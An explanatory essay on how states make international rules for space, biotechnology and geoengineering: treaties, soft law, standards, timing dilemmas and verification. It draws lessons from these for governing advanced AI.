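# International rules for biotechnology, geoengineering and space, and what they suggest for governing AI

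## What international rules are, and what it means to govern after deployment

International technology governance means making rules between states for technologies whose effects cross borders. It includes treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and a much larger body of guidelines, codes and technical specifications that have no legal force of their own. The rules usually come after the technology is in use, and some technologies still have none. Much of the experience comes from biotechnology, space and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), and people who work on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to it for precedents.

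In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before any state had stationed any there. They have never agreed on a binding limit to the number of satellites, or to the debris that satellites and rockets leave behind. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted 44,964 objects in orbit at the end of 2025. Only 16,946 of them were payloads, meaning satellites and other objects built to perform a function in space, and operators had added 4,409 payloads that year. The agency's running tally for 2 November 2026 lists about 15,800 working satellites (ESA, 2026).

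The ban on stationing nuclear weapons in space came before any were stationed there, but after the two Cold War powers had tested them there. According to the Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026), the harmful effects of nuclear testing helped bring both powers to accept restrictions. The ban may not last. The Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026) quotes the head of US Space Command as saying that Russia is thinking about a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in low orbit. The German foreign-policy institute SWP (2025) described a consensus that Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite under suspicion, was not a live weapon.

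### Treaties, soft law and technical standards

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties, a convention or a protocol counts as a treaty if states concluded it in writing and under international law. A pledge between a government and a company falls outside this definition. Companies do not become parties to such treaties, so a treaty applies to them through the states that have authority over them. For example, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its private operators do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them (text reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*).

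Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and codes that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends it for fast-moving technologies in *Emerging technology governance* (2023) because governments, firms and researchers can write it together while the technology is still taking shape. They can also revise it without getting every parliament's approval again. However, a state or company can ignore soft law without legal consequence.

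A technical standard is a published specification of how to make, test or manage something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The OECD counts standards as soft law, but they have a separate name here because engineers usually draft them, in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and because a standard has to be exact enough to test against. For example, a declaration might commit its signatories to keeping orbits clean, while the standard that ESA introduced for its own missions in 2023 sets two numerical conditions for a spacecraft in low orbit at the end of its work. The spacecraft must come down in less than five years, and its total probability of colliding with anything larger than a centimetre before then must stay below one in a thousand.

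Rules move between these forms. In 2002 a committee of space agencies published voluntary guidelines on debris, which now include a 25-year limit on how long a dead satellite may stay in low orbit. According to ESA, the guidelines have since served as a baseline for national legislation and a starting point for technical standards. A state can make the limit binding through licensing. If it has to authorise private launches, it needs some form of permit, and the office that issues the permit can make the 25-year limit a condition. An operator that exceeds the limit then breaks national law. The guideline is still voluntary between states, so an operator in a country that has not adopted the limit can exceed it without breaking the law.

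A law can also make a standard legally binding without copying its text, by requiring equipment to meet a certain numbered standard. If the law cites a dated edition, the legal duty stays the same when engineers revise the standard. Without a date, the standards body in effect amends the law each time it publishes a new edition, and no parliament votes on the change. A contract can also make a standard binding, but only for the work it covers. ESA's five-year limit, for example, applies only to ESA's own projects, and manufacturers must meet it as a condition of working on them.

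Soft law can also become treaty law. The UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), known as Resolution 1884, welcomed statements by the United States and the Soviet Union that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space, and called on all states to refrain from doing so. Four years later, Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty turned that request into a legal obligation. The content had hardly changed, but the treaty's parties were now bound by it and had to give a year's notice before leaving.

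In *A theory of international technology regulation*, the political scientist Florian Rabitz is sceptical of such sequences. He argues that treaties on mature technologies tend to write down existing practice, and points to the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s, which closely mirrored informal arrangements from the 1960s and 1970s. Resolution 1884 fits his description in one respect, since both superpowers had declared their position before the treaty existed, but there was no industry of orbiting warheads to accommodate. Writing down existing practice is useful when that practice is restraint, though it achieves little when the practice does harm.

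### How a treaty takes effect

Negotiators begin by adopting a text. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that helped draft the text must normally consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

Many bodies choose consensus, which means that a text passes without a vote if no delegation objects. The UN's records list the General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), another forerunner of the Outer Space Treaty, as "adopted without vote", while the treaty's preamble describes it as "adopted unanimously". A government that dislikes a text can let it pass without objecting even if it would not have voted for it, so the two phrases differ in meaning, though people often use them interchangeably.

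Consensus gives every delegation a veto, which usually leads to delay and vague wording. Majority voting helps less than one might expect, because two-thirds of a conference can adopt a text over a state's objection but cannot oblige that state to join. If the outvoted state is the one with the rockets or the laboratories, the treaty will not bind the state whose participation matters most.

Signature comes next. It fixes the text as final and signals that the government intends to join. It usually does not bind the government to the treaty, but under Article 18 of the United Nations convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party.

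Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. It often follows a domestic vote, and it takes effect internationally when the government deposits a document with whoever keeps the treaty. These steps can be months apart. In 1967, the United States signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January, the Senate consented on 25 April, the president ratified it on 24 May, and the government deposited the ratification on 10 October. A state that did not sign in time can join later by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

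Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds anyone. The text normally sets the condition for it, and if it sets none, all the negotiating states must have consented. The Outer Space Treaty required five ratifications, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. According to the U.S. Department of State's list of dates, seven governments, among them Finland, Hungary and Sierra Leone, had deposited their ratifications by the middle of July 1967. The treaty bound none of them until 10 October, when the three named powers deposited theirs and it entered into force. Such a condition guarantees that the rule will cover the states that matter most, but it also lets any one of them hold up the whole treaty by delaying its ratification. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force less than nine months after signature, while the Vienna Convention, adopted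 in May 1969, took until January 1980.

Even then, a treaty binds each state only from the date that state consents to it. France ratified the Outer Space Treaty in 1970. China acceded at the end of 1983, more than thirteen years after it launched its first satellite. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024) lists 115 parties as of June 2024, and another 23 countries that had signed but not ratified. A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state agrees, although a rule can come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law. Similarly, an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty needs the acceptance of a majority of the parties, and then applies only to those that accept it. Updating an old treaty for a new technology can therefore leave some parties under the old text and others under the new one.

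### The stages of deployment

Deployment means the use of a technology outside research, at a scale where it can affect people who did not choose it. A technology's development and use can be divided into four stages. The first is research, when people work on the technology in laboratories, on paper or in simulations. The second is initial testing, when someone operates it in the real world once or a few times. The third is commercial or military use, when firms sell it or armed forces field it, and this is where deployment begins. The fourth is wide dependence, when so much relies on the technology that removing it would cause serious harm.

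Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back to space, is at the early end. Nobody has deployed it at a scale that affects the climate, and Rabitz still classes it as a set of technical proposals, though they have entered mainstream climate debate. Satellites are at the far end, since navigation, weather forecasting and communications depend on them. Nuclear weapons in orbit got as far as a first test but did not reach military use.

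Applications of biotechnology are at different stages of development. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially since the 1990s, and much of medicine depends on engineered organisms, so the field as a whole is in wide use. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural cells, is still at the research stage. A general statement about biotechnology's stage will usually be wrong for some applications, so the stage that matters for a rule is that of the particular application.

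Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, presents another difficulty because it is already widely used by companies, governments and the public but is still changing fast. Regulators face broadly similar questions about a satellite launched twenty years ago and one launched today. A new AI model, however, may have abilities, and therefore risks, that its predecessor lacked, so one generation can be in wide use while the next is first being tested.

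Governing after deployment means writing rules for something people already do. Rule-makers have better evidence than anyone had at the research stage, because benefits and harms have begun to show. But the rules now have to take something away from firms with customers or armies with equipment, which will ask for exemptions and long transition periods. Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty also does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place before the treaty entered into force for that state. And a ban on further use may not undo the effects of earlier use. For example, ESA expects collisions among existing debris to keep adding fragments in low orbit even if all launches stop.

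### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the institutions that regulate it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant did much to establish the name, and edited a book on the subject in 2011 with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Larry Downes had already argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Downes mostly welcomed the gap because it gave innovators room, but most academic writers since have worried about it. Treaties give them some reason to worry, because a text that names a particular technique or threshold may be out of date before enough states have ratified it. But the gap varies, because states can move quickly when the most powerful of them want the same thing. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted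 rival drafts of a space treaty in June 1966, and the General Assembly approved a common text that December.

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change before its harms are known and hard to change once they are. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as the "dilemma of control". Early on, nobody can predict the social consequences well enough to know what to forbid. By the time the consequences are clear, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, so changing it is slow and expensive. The OECD describes the early problem as a danger that rules will constrain too much. The two versions are compatible, because rules written before the consequences are understood are likely to forbid the wrong things. The dilemma is weaker when the harms are easy to foresee, as they were with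 orbiting warheads.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. A legislature that could pass a law in a day would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would not know what to write while a technology was new. Fossil fuels change slowly and their harms are well understood, yet they remain very hard to regulate because so much has been built around them. Faster procedures, such as soft law and standards that engineers can revise, help with pacing. To address the dilemma, the OECD recommends anticipation, which means studying a technology's possible effects during its development, though it concedes that predicting the technology's exact path may be impossible. Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, and advised decision-makers to prefer technologies and arrangements that stay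 easy to change if they prove to be mistakes.

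## Why states tend to agree too early or too late

Collingridge's dilemma applies to any regulator, even a single government with full authority over its industries. Governments that negotiate with each other have a further difficulty, because no higher authority can impose a rule on them. Rabitz, in the *Review of International Studies* in 2025, combined these difficulties into a theory of why international rules for technology are so often weak. While a technology is new, states want such different things that they can agree only on undemanding rules. Later they could agree on more, but by then industries, habits and laws have formed around the technology, and a new treaty mostly gives legal force to rules that already exist.

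The theory depends on how strong, or "deep", an agreement is. In *Technology and International Institutions*, Rabitz (2023) judges depth by how binding the rules are, how precisely they prescribe behaviour, and how extensively measures such as reporting, monitoring and financial help are used to make states comply. A conference declaration in favour of responsible use is shallow by all three criteria. A protocol that sets a numerical limit and obliges states to report on their compliance with it is much deeper.

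### Why early agreements are shallow

A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain from cooperating but each has reason not to. Rabitz argues that new technologies create unusually severe ones, partly because a few states hold most of the equipment, expertise and patents. When a technology benefits its owner but endangers the neighbours, as a nuclear reactor near a border can, the owner wants rules that let it keep running the reactor, while the neighbours want less risk or compensation for bearing it. Other technologies have benefits that are easy to share, such as a satellite that helps countries prepare for natural disasters. Countries without satellites would like the owner to have a duty to supply the data, but the owner pays for the satellite and is wary of such a duty.

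Governments disagree more about rules when a technology is concentrated in fewer countries, a pattern Rabitz points to in several fields. States with strong cyberwarfare capabilities are less interested in international controls than states without them. Governments with weak agricultural biotechnology sectors want precautionary rules, while those with strong sectors want rules that don't restrict their exports of genetically modified food.

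These differences should shrink as other countries buy, copy or catch up with the technology, but a few states can still have much more at stake than the rest after seventy years. Four countries deployed the first pressurised water reactors in the 1950s, and by 2024 reactors were operating in 32 countries. But China, France and the United States had half of the world's reactors.

Uncertainty is the other early obstacle. Governments may not know whether a technology causes harm, whether anyone can make it work at scale, or whether it will ever sell. A government that cannot tell whether modified insects will cross its border cannot easily judge how much it would benefit from a rule on them. Two governments can then start from different assumptions and honestly reach opposite conclusions. A government that never wanted the rule can also use uncertainty as a reason to keep asking for more research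 indefinitely. These problems ease as data accumulate. Rabitz places AI, for now, among the technologies that face both early obstacles, because its risks and benefits are deeply uncertain and a few countries do most of the research.

### Why late agreements change little

States could reduce early disagreement by waiting until they know more and want more similar things, but the technology would meanwhile become harder to change as industries, habits and laws form around it. This is called lock-in. In Rabitz's example, an electric car begins as little more than a vehicle and gradually acquires infrastructure, interest groups and organisations whose routines depend on it. He thinks lock-in has several causes. Large producers have lower costs, a network becomes more useful as more people join it, and officials get used to the rules they administer.

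Rabitz adds that early soft law contributes to lock-in. States that negotiate a treaty on a mature technology usually build on the guidelines and declarations they adopted when they could agree on little else, so the weakness of the early text carries over into the treaty. The rules become legally binding, but their content stays much the same. His main evidence is the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s, including those that followed the Chernobyl accident.

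This finding is a problem for anyone who recommends soft law as a quick first step. The OECD argues for soft law on the grounds that governments can easily revise it, but if Rabitz is right, they often do not. However, continuity alone is weak evidence of lock-in, because states also keep rules that work. Showing lock-in requires arguing that a better rule was available and that states would have chosen it if they had been free to. For nuclear safety, he can cite specialists who thought the regime needed much stronger monitoring. The argument still depends on what states would have done in different circumstances, and readers will differ on how convincing they find it.

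Lock-in may also start before a technology is deployed. Rabitz sees strong signs of this in climate plans that rely on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale. Hardly any of the machinery exists yet, but according to Rabitz, most governments already count on using it later this century.

### Synthetic biology as a test

Synthetic biology is the design or re-engineering of living things. It includes gene drives, engineered genes that pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. Rabitz chose the field as a typical new technology. He found no lock-in so far, so the case can test only his explanation of early agreements.

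The rules he found are all shallow. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed military and other hostile uses at their review conferences but haven't prescribed anything specific. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on nature, and its Cartagena Protocol on the safety of modified organisms, states have adopted non-binding decisions that mostly repeat existing commitments. There are no dedicated international standards for assessing the risks, and poorer countries that want to use the technology get almost no organised help.

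Rabitz attributes this to the two early obstacles. Governments still have trouble defining synthetic biology and distinguishing it from older genetic engineering. Research is concentrated in China and a few industrialised countries, while countries with little research capacity ask for access to the technology and a share of the profits, or for protection from the risks. The United States in particular has resisted rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or subject their products to burdensome assessments. It has also never ratified the biodiversity convention, so a binding rule adopted under the convention would not have covered it.

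The divisions over synthetic biology were clear at the convention's 2016 conference in Mexico. According to IPS's *New Technologies in Debate in Biodiversity Conference* (2016), African and Caribbean countries, supported by Bolivia, El Salvador and Venezuela, wanted a moratorium, meaning an agreed suspension of an activity, usually until stated conditions are met. Australia, Brazil and Canada led the countries that wanted the convention to accept synthetic biology. Some of the concern was commercial, because researchers were developing a synthetic vanilla flavour that threatened the income of farmers in Madagascar, Uganda and elsewhere. IPS also lists Brazil among the countries that would be affected by a synthetic version of vetiver, a plant fragrance. But Brazil is one of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, and its position in Mexico is what the theory would predict for a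 country with a strong biotechnology sector.

The draft declaration in Mexico avoided the word "moratorium" and invited countries to postpone the research. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives* (2018) recounts that campaigners tried again two years later, this time for a moratorium on releasing gene drives into the environment, and that states again did not adopt a formal one. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also alleges that a public-relations firm used $1.6 million from the Gates Foundation to recruit at least 65 people to the convention's online forum on synthetic biology. If that is accurate, organised interests were forming around gene drives while the technology was still at the research stage. Rabitz found no coherent lobby for synthetic biology as a whole. That may be true, but a lobby for one application could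 be enough to influence the rules for that application.

At the October 2026 conference in Armenia, states adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, as reported in Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. Such decisions are generally not legally binding, so they do not make the regime much deeper in Rabitz's sense.

The case fits the theory well, though it does not show how much each obstacle contributes. *Institutional Drift in International Biotechnology Regulation* (Rabitz, 2019), an earlier study of biotechnology rules that had failed to keep up, found that gaps in knowledge explained the failure better than conflicting interests did. That is encouraging, since research can fill gaps in knowledge more easily than diplomats can change what a government wants.

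Shallow rules were also less clearly a mistake. Rabitz argues that deeper ones would have captured more of the benefits and reduced more of the risks. But in his 2023 work he concedes that precise rules are harder to apply to situations nobody anticipated, and a field that still lacks an agreed definition will produce many such situations. Some of the vagueness in the biodiversity decisions may be a sensible response to ignorance. The lack of risk-assessment standards is harder to defend, because such standards would help reduce that ignorance.

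### A numerical illustration of timing

The small example below, which is not from Rabitz, uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the timing problem.

In this example, *t* is the number of years since a technology appeared, from 0 to 10. The deepest agreement states could reach grows steadily, as *t*/10, while the room left for changing the technology shrinks as 1 − *t*/10. An agreement is useful only if it is deep and there is still something for it to change, so its usefulness is measured as the product of the two. In the last column, states share information about the technology, and the feasible depth reaches its maximum in five years instead of ten.

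| Year | Feasible depth | Remaining room for change | Product | Product with shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without shared information, the product peaks at 0.25 in year 5, so even states with perfect timing get only a quarter of what a full-depth agreement at the start would have given them. Sharing information doubles the peak to 0.5, still in year 5. After that, delay only lowers the product, because the agreement can't get any deeper.

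Slowing lock-in has a similar effect. If the room for change shrank half as fast, as 1 − *t*/20, and depth grew at its original rate, the product would also reach 0.5, but only in year 10. The technology could therefore do harm for five more years without a strong rule. Collingridge preferred this remedy, and advised choosing technologies that stay easy to change.

The same arithmetic can represent the concern about soft law. Suppose an early declaration removes a fifth of the room for change that would otherwise remain. The peak falls from 0.25 to 0.20. But if the declaration also sets up the information-sharing that brings full depth forward to year 5, the peak is 0.40, higher than the 0.25 reached without a declaration. On these assumptions, a weak early text is worth having if it produces knowledge that states would otherwise lack, but makes things worse if it only records what they could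 agree on at the time.

The example simplifies how depth and lock-in change. In reality, neither moves in a straight line, and one accident can change both. Some states may lose from a strong rule however much everyone knows, in which case the feasible depth never reaches 1. The example also leaves out the number of states that join and the quality of the rule. A demanding treaty may attract fewer states, and a deep agreement on the wrong rule could be worse than none. Finally, the example assumes that information brings states closer together, but sometimes the leading state learns how much it would give up and becomes less willing to agree.

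### When a few powerful states are enough

Rabitz's claim that concentration impedes agreement conflicts with an older argument in international relations, which holds that a small group of powerful states can create and maintain rules that benefit everyone. Such a group has few members to satisfy, and each is big enough to know that the rules may collapse without its support. Rabitz acknowledges this argument but associates it with certain issues unrelated to technology.

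Whether agreement is easier when few hold a technology probably depends on who would suffer from it. Two superpowers dominated space technology in 1966, and they went from rival drafts to a common text in six months. Each was a likely target of the other's orbiting weapons. The owner of a reactor near a border, by contrast, gets the electricity but shares the danger with people who have no say. Concentration should therefore help agreement when the owners mainly threaten each other, and hurt it when they mainly threaten outsiders.

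This amendment is compatible with Rabitz's argument, which already allows that states can make joint gains when all of them expect a technology to do more harm than good. But it means an observer needs to know whether the countries that have a technology are afraid of it, as well as how many there are. A small group can agree quickly, but it may write rules that suit its own members and are unfair to other countries.

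### Commercial rivalry

Rivalry between national industries can also stop states from cooperating. *Technology Competition and International Co-operation* (Kim and Urpelainen, 2014) examines when this happens, using a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how each side's best choice depends on the other's. In the model, rivalry blocks cooperation when governments both have "techno-nationalist" preferences, which roughly means that they care whether their own industries win, and have very unequal abilities to capture the new market. The states that expect to lose then refuse to cooperate, and there is no treaty.

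Rivalry can also help. A government that invests in a new technology for selfish reasons may make it cheaper for everyone, which lowers the cost of joining a treaty that requires it. In Kim and Urpelainen's example from European climate policy, Denmark and Germany supported their renewable energy industries to make them more competitive. This made renewable energy cheaper for other European countries, which could then cut emissions at lower cost. The concentration of the technology in a few countries was a temporary advantage here, because those countries paid for the expensive early stage.

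*Industrial Policy and Global Public Goods Provision* (Andres, 2023) models a related trade-off with two countries and two periods. Protecting a young clean-energy industry raises prices at first, but it may leave a second strong producer in the market, and the greater competition can increase the gains from trade later. The dissertation *Going green for gold* argues that firms with an advantage in cleaner production support environmental treaties that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

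All of this work concerns technologies that treaties are meant to spread. Cheap wind turbines help a climate agreement because the agreement needs more people to use them. When using a technology is itself dangerous, a price war hinders agreement, because it brings more users and more lock-in before any rule exists. The exception is when a safer rival product replaces the dangerous one. For technologies without a safer substitute, the pessimistic half of Kim and Urpelainen's result is more relevant.

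### Not knowing who will win

If states that expect to lose refuse to cooperate, agreement might be easier to reach before anyone knows who the losers will be. A government that does not know whether it will own a technology or be harmed by it has some reason to want a rule that is fair to both sides. Rabitz writes that most scholars in his tradition think uncertainty harms cooperation, but his wording allows for exceptions.

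Suppose two states are considering a limit on a technology that one of them will come to dominate. The limit would leave the dominant state 3 units worse off and the other state 5 units better off. If each thinks it has an even chance of dominating, each expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1, and both sign. Once it is clear which state will dominate, that state refuses, because signing would leave it 3 units worse off. With these numbers, a state will sign as long as it puts its own chance of dominating below 62.5%. If both put their own chance at 70%, both will refuse, even though at least one of them must be overconfident.

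So the argument holds only if governments judge their prospects honestly, and those that have just announced a national strategy for a technology may not. It also concerns uncertainty about who will lead, which makes it easier for governments to accept whatever the rule turns out to be. Rabitz means uncertainty about what the technology does, which makes it hard to say what a rule should require. The best time for a treaty would be when governments understand the danger but cannot yet tell who will profit. With synthetic biology, the situation was reversed, as it was fairly clear by 2016 which countries were ahead, but nobody could say with much confidence what a released gene drive would do.

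### Issue linkage and institutional design

Rabitz presents his theory as a tendency and does not claim that regulation always fails. Technologies differ, and agreement is easier when providers can exclude non-contributors from the benefits, which prevents free riding. The design of an agreement can also offset some of the difficulty. The device he discusses most is issue linkage, in which states trade concessions on unrelated subjects. Each state gives way on something that matters little to it but a great deal to its partner, so both may gain from a deal even if they want very different rules for a technology. However, each added subject complicates the bargaining, and a suitable trade may not exist.

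*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses one such trade in a model of a technology race. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, the pact can prevent a race only for certain gaps between the leader and its rival. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty involved a similar trade, in which states without nuclear weapons gave up seeking them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

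A linkage also has to produce the promised benefits. Many countries with rich biodiversity want a share of companies' profits from genetic data, and the parties to the biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund to provide it. The fund aims to raise at least $1 billion a year from companies that use such data. At the close of the October 2026 conference it had only $10,000 in pledges, according to the conservation group WWF, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*. A government deciding whether to drop its demand for a moratorium in return for a share of the benefits would have good reason to ask for the money first.

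## Why some technologies are harder to check than others

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It is much harder for a government to check whether a rival has stopped making a weapon than whether money has arrived in a fund, and the government may refuse to give up its own weapons until it can check. Verification is easy for some technologies, but for others states have never found a method they could all accept.

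Technologies are hard to check partly because they are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. But almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone doesn't explain why states have limited battleships and nuclear missiles but not modern drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

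### Detection and disclosure

Inspectors need enough access to detect violations, but too much access may reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Andrew Coe examined this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020).

Suppose one could score inspections for intrusiveness from 0 to 10, and that catching a violation takes at least a 4. The two sides have room to agree if the inspected state will tolerate anything up to 6, but not if it will tolerate only 3. Poor distinguishability raises the minimum needed to catch a violation, and high integration lowers the maximum the state will tolerate. Politics also affects the maximum, because a government that badly wants a treaty will expose more to get it.

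Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones: its physical properties, how far military and civilian development overlap, how its owners deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour that a cargo ship lacks, and disguising it would make it less effective as a battleship. Many military drones, by contrast, look the same as civilian ones.

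They judge integration by how many uses a technology has and how much each unit costs, since cheap technologies spread further. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones will also see how the country could produce other military drones in a war. The same visit could give away the design of a valuable commercial power system. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns much less about the rest of the country's forces, because nuclear technology has few uses and its owners usually keep it separate from everything else.

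Governments can avoid some of these problems by relying on their own satellites and spies. They need nobody's permission to do this, but it works only if military and civilian uses look different from the outside.

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited German arms production, and Germany could not refuse inspection. Allied inspectors had to check a country with 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. According to the study's appendix, which draws on the work of the historian Richard Shuster, inspectors struggled to tell general-purpose machines from machines for making weapons. One firm produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Inspectors had to keep coming back, often without warning, in case a factory had secretly switched to making weapons, and few undefeated countries would agree to such inspections.

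### The four combinations

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 armament technologies that states have used since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and wrote a case study of each technology to rate both variables as high or low. Five technologies changed category as they developed, which makes 29 cases in all. The agreement counts in the last column below come from the article's case descriptions.

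| Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Example | Cases | Cases with some agreed or imposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Long-range missiles since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | Low | Nuclear technology | 6 | 3 |
| Easy | High | Naval vessels | 16 | 16, including 3 imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard | High | Biotechnology since 1953 | 5 | 1 |

Long-range missiles are the most instructive case because the same two rivals failed to agree on limits at first and later succeeded. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Space launchers were larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos.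 The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the SALT negotiations.

Other things had changed by then, including the balance of forces and the quality of reconnaissance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a declassified American intelligence estimate from 1971 based its distinction on visible differences between the rockets, and that better satellites had little to do with it. The reply is reasonable, but a government can use a silo's appearance only if it can photograph the silo, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

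Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, because a plant that serves power stations can also serve a weapons programme. States nevertheless accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give them less reason to attack.

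Large weapons such as warships are easier to check than smaller ones. The Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without any inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. Later treaties covered smaller weapons, which did require inspections, but states restricted those inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles stopped after a set period.

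Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953, and they expect it to include AI. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons.

### How far the evidence goes

The counts suggest that states are much more likely to agree on limits when military use is easy to recognise. They agreed on some limit in all 18 cases where it was easy, compared with four of the 11 where it was hard. Integration makes less difference to whether states agree. Among the hard-to-distinguish technologies, they limited three of six with low integration and one of five with high integration, a small gap based on very few cases. Integration has a clearer effect on the form of the agreement.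 For widely used technologies, states relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspectors.

With so few cases, the ratings need to be accurate, but they depend on judgement. Researchers using the code book must weigh the attributes and give an overall score even when the attributes conflict. Air defence systems, for example, are expensive, which counts against integration, but Vaynman and Volpe rated them high on integration because they have so many uses.

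The rating of chemistry is harder to accept. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as niche weapons whose civilian counterparts are found throughout the economy. Yet they put chemistry with the low-integration technologies and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemistry belonged there too, the dead zone would contain the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has an extensive inspection system. Biology also has wide military uses in medicine and protection, which may justify separating the two, but a central result of the study depends on that choice.

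The theory is also hard to refute in the middle categories. It predicts "modest" prospects there, so Vaynman and Volpe can count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear inspections as consistent with it. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support, because they consider a treaty without verification flawed. The cases are not independent either, since the 1990 treaty alone covers several of the conventional weapons.

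The study excludes components and production technologies, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. Nearly all of them would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreement, so including them would have made the theory look better. But states had little reason to limit those technologies in the first place.

Distinguishability depends partly on what governments choose to do, as well as on the technology itself. Governments chose to put missiles in silos, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 required visible differences between certain kinds of bomber so that each side could count the other's. If negotiators can write such differences into a treaty, a technology may be easier to control than we would expect from its rating.

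Finally, the claim holds only with all else equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too, and they do not argue that technology decides the outcome. We can conclude from their study that biotechnology is harder to verify than battleships, but we need historical evidence to judge how much that explains a particular failure. The Biological Weapons Convention is the best case to examine.

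### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work with the same organisms for peaceful and protective purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify. The same material can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, so an inspector would have to establish what the people in the laboratory intend to do with it.

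The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors, which puts it at zero on the scale of inspection intrusiveness used earlier. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Negotiators accepted the risk that some states would cheat. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not think it needed them for deterrence, so it could accept a ban that others might break.

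The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official role was to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected otherwise but could not prove it. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

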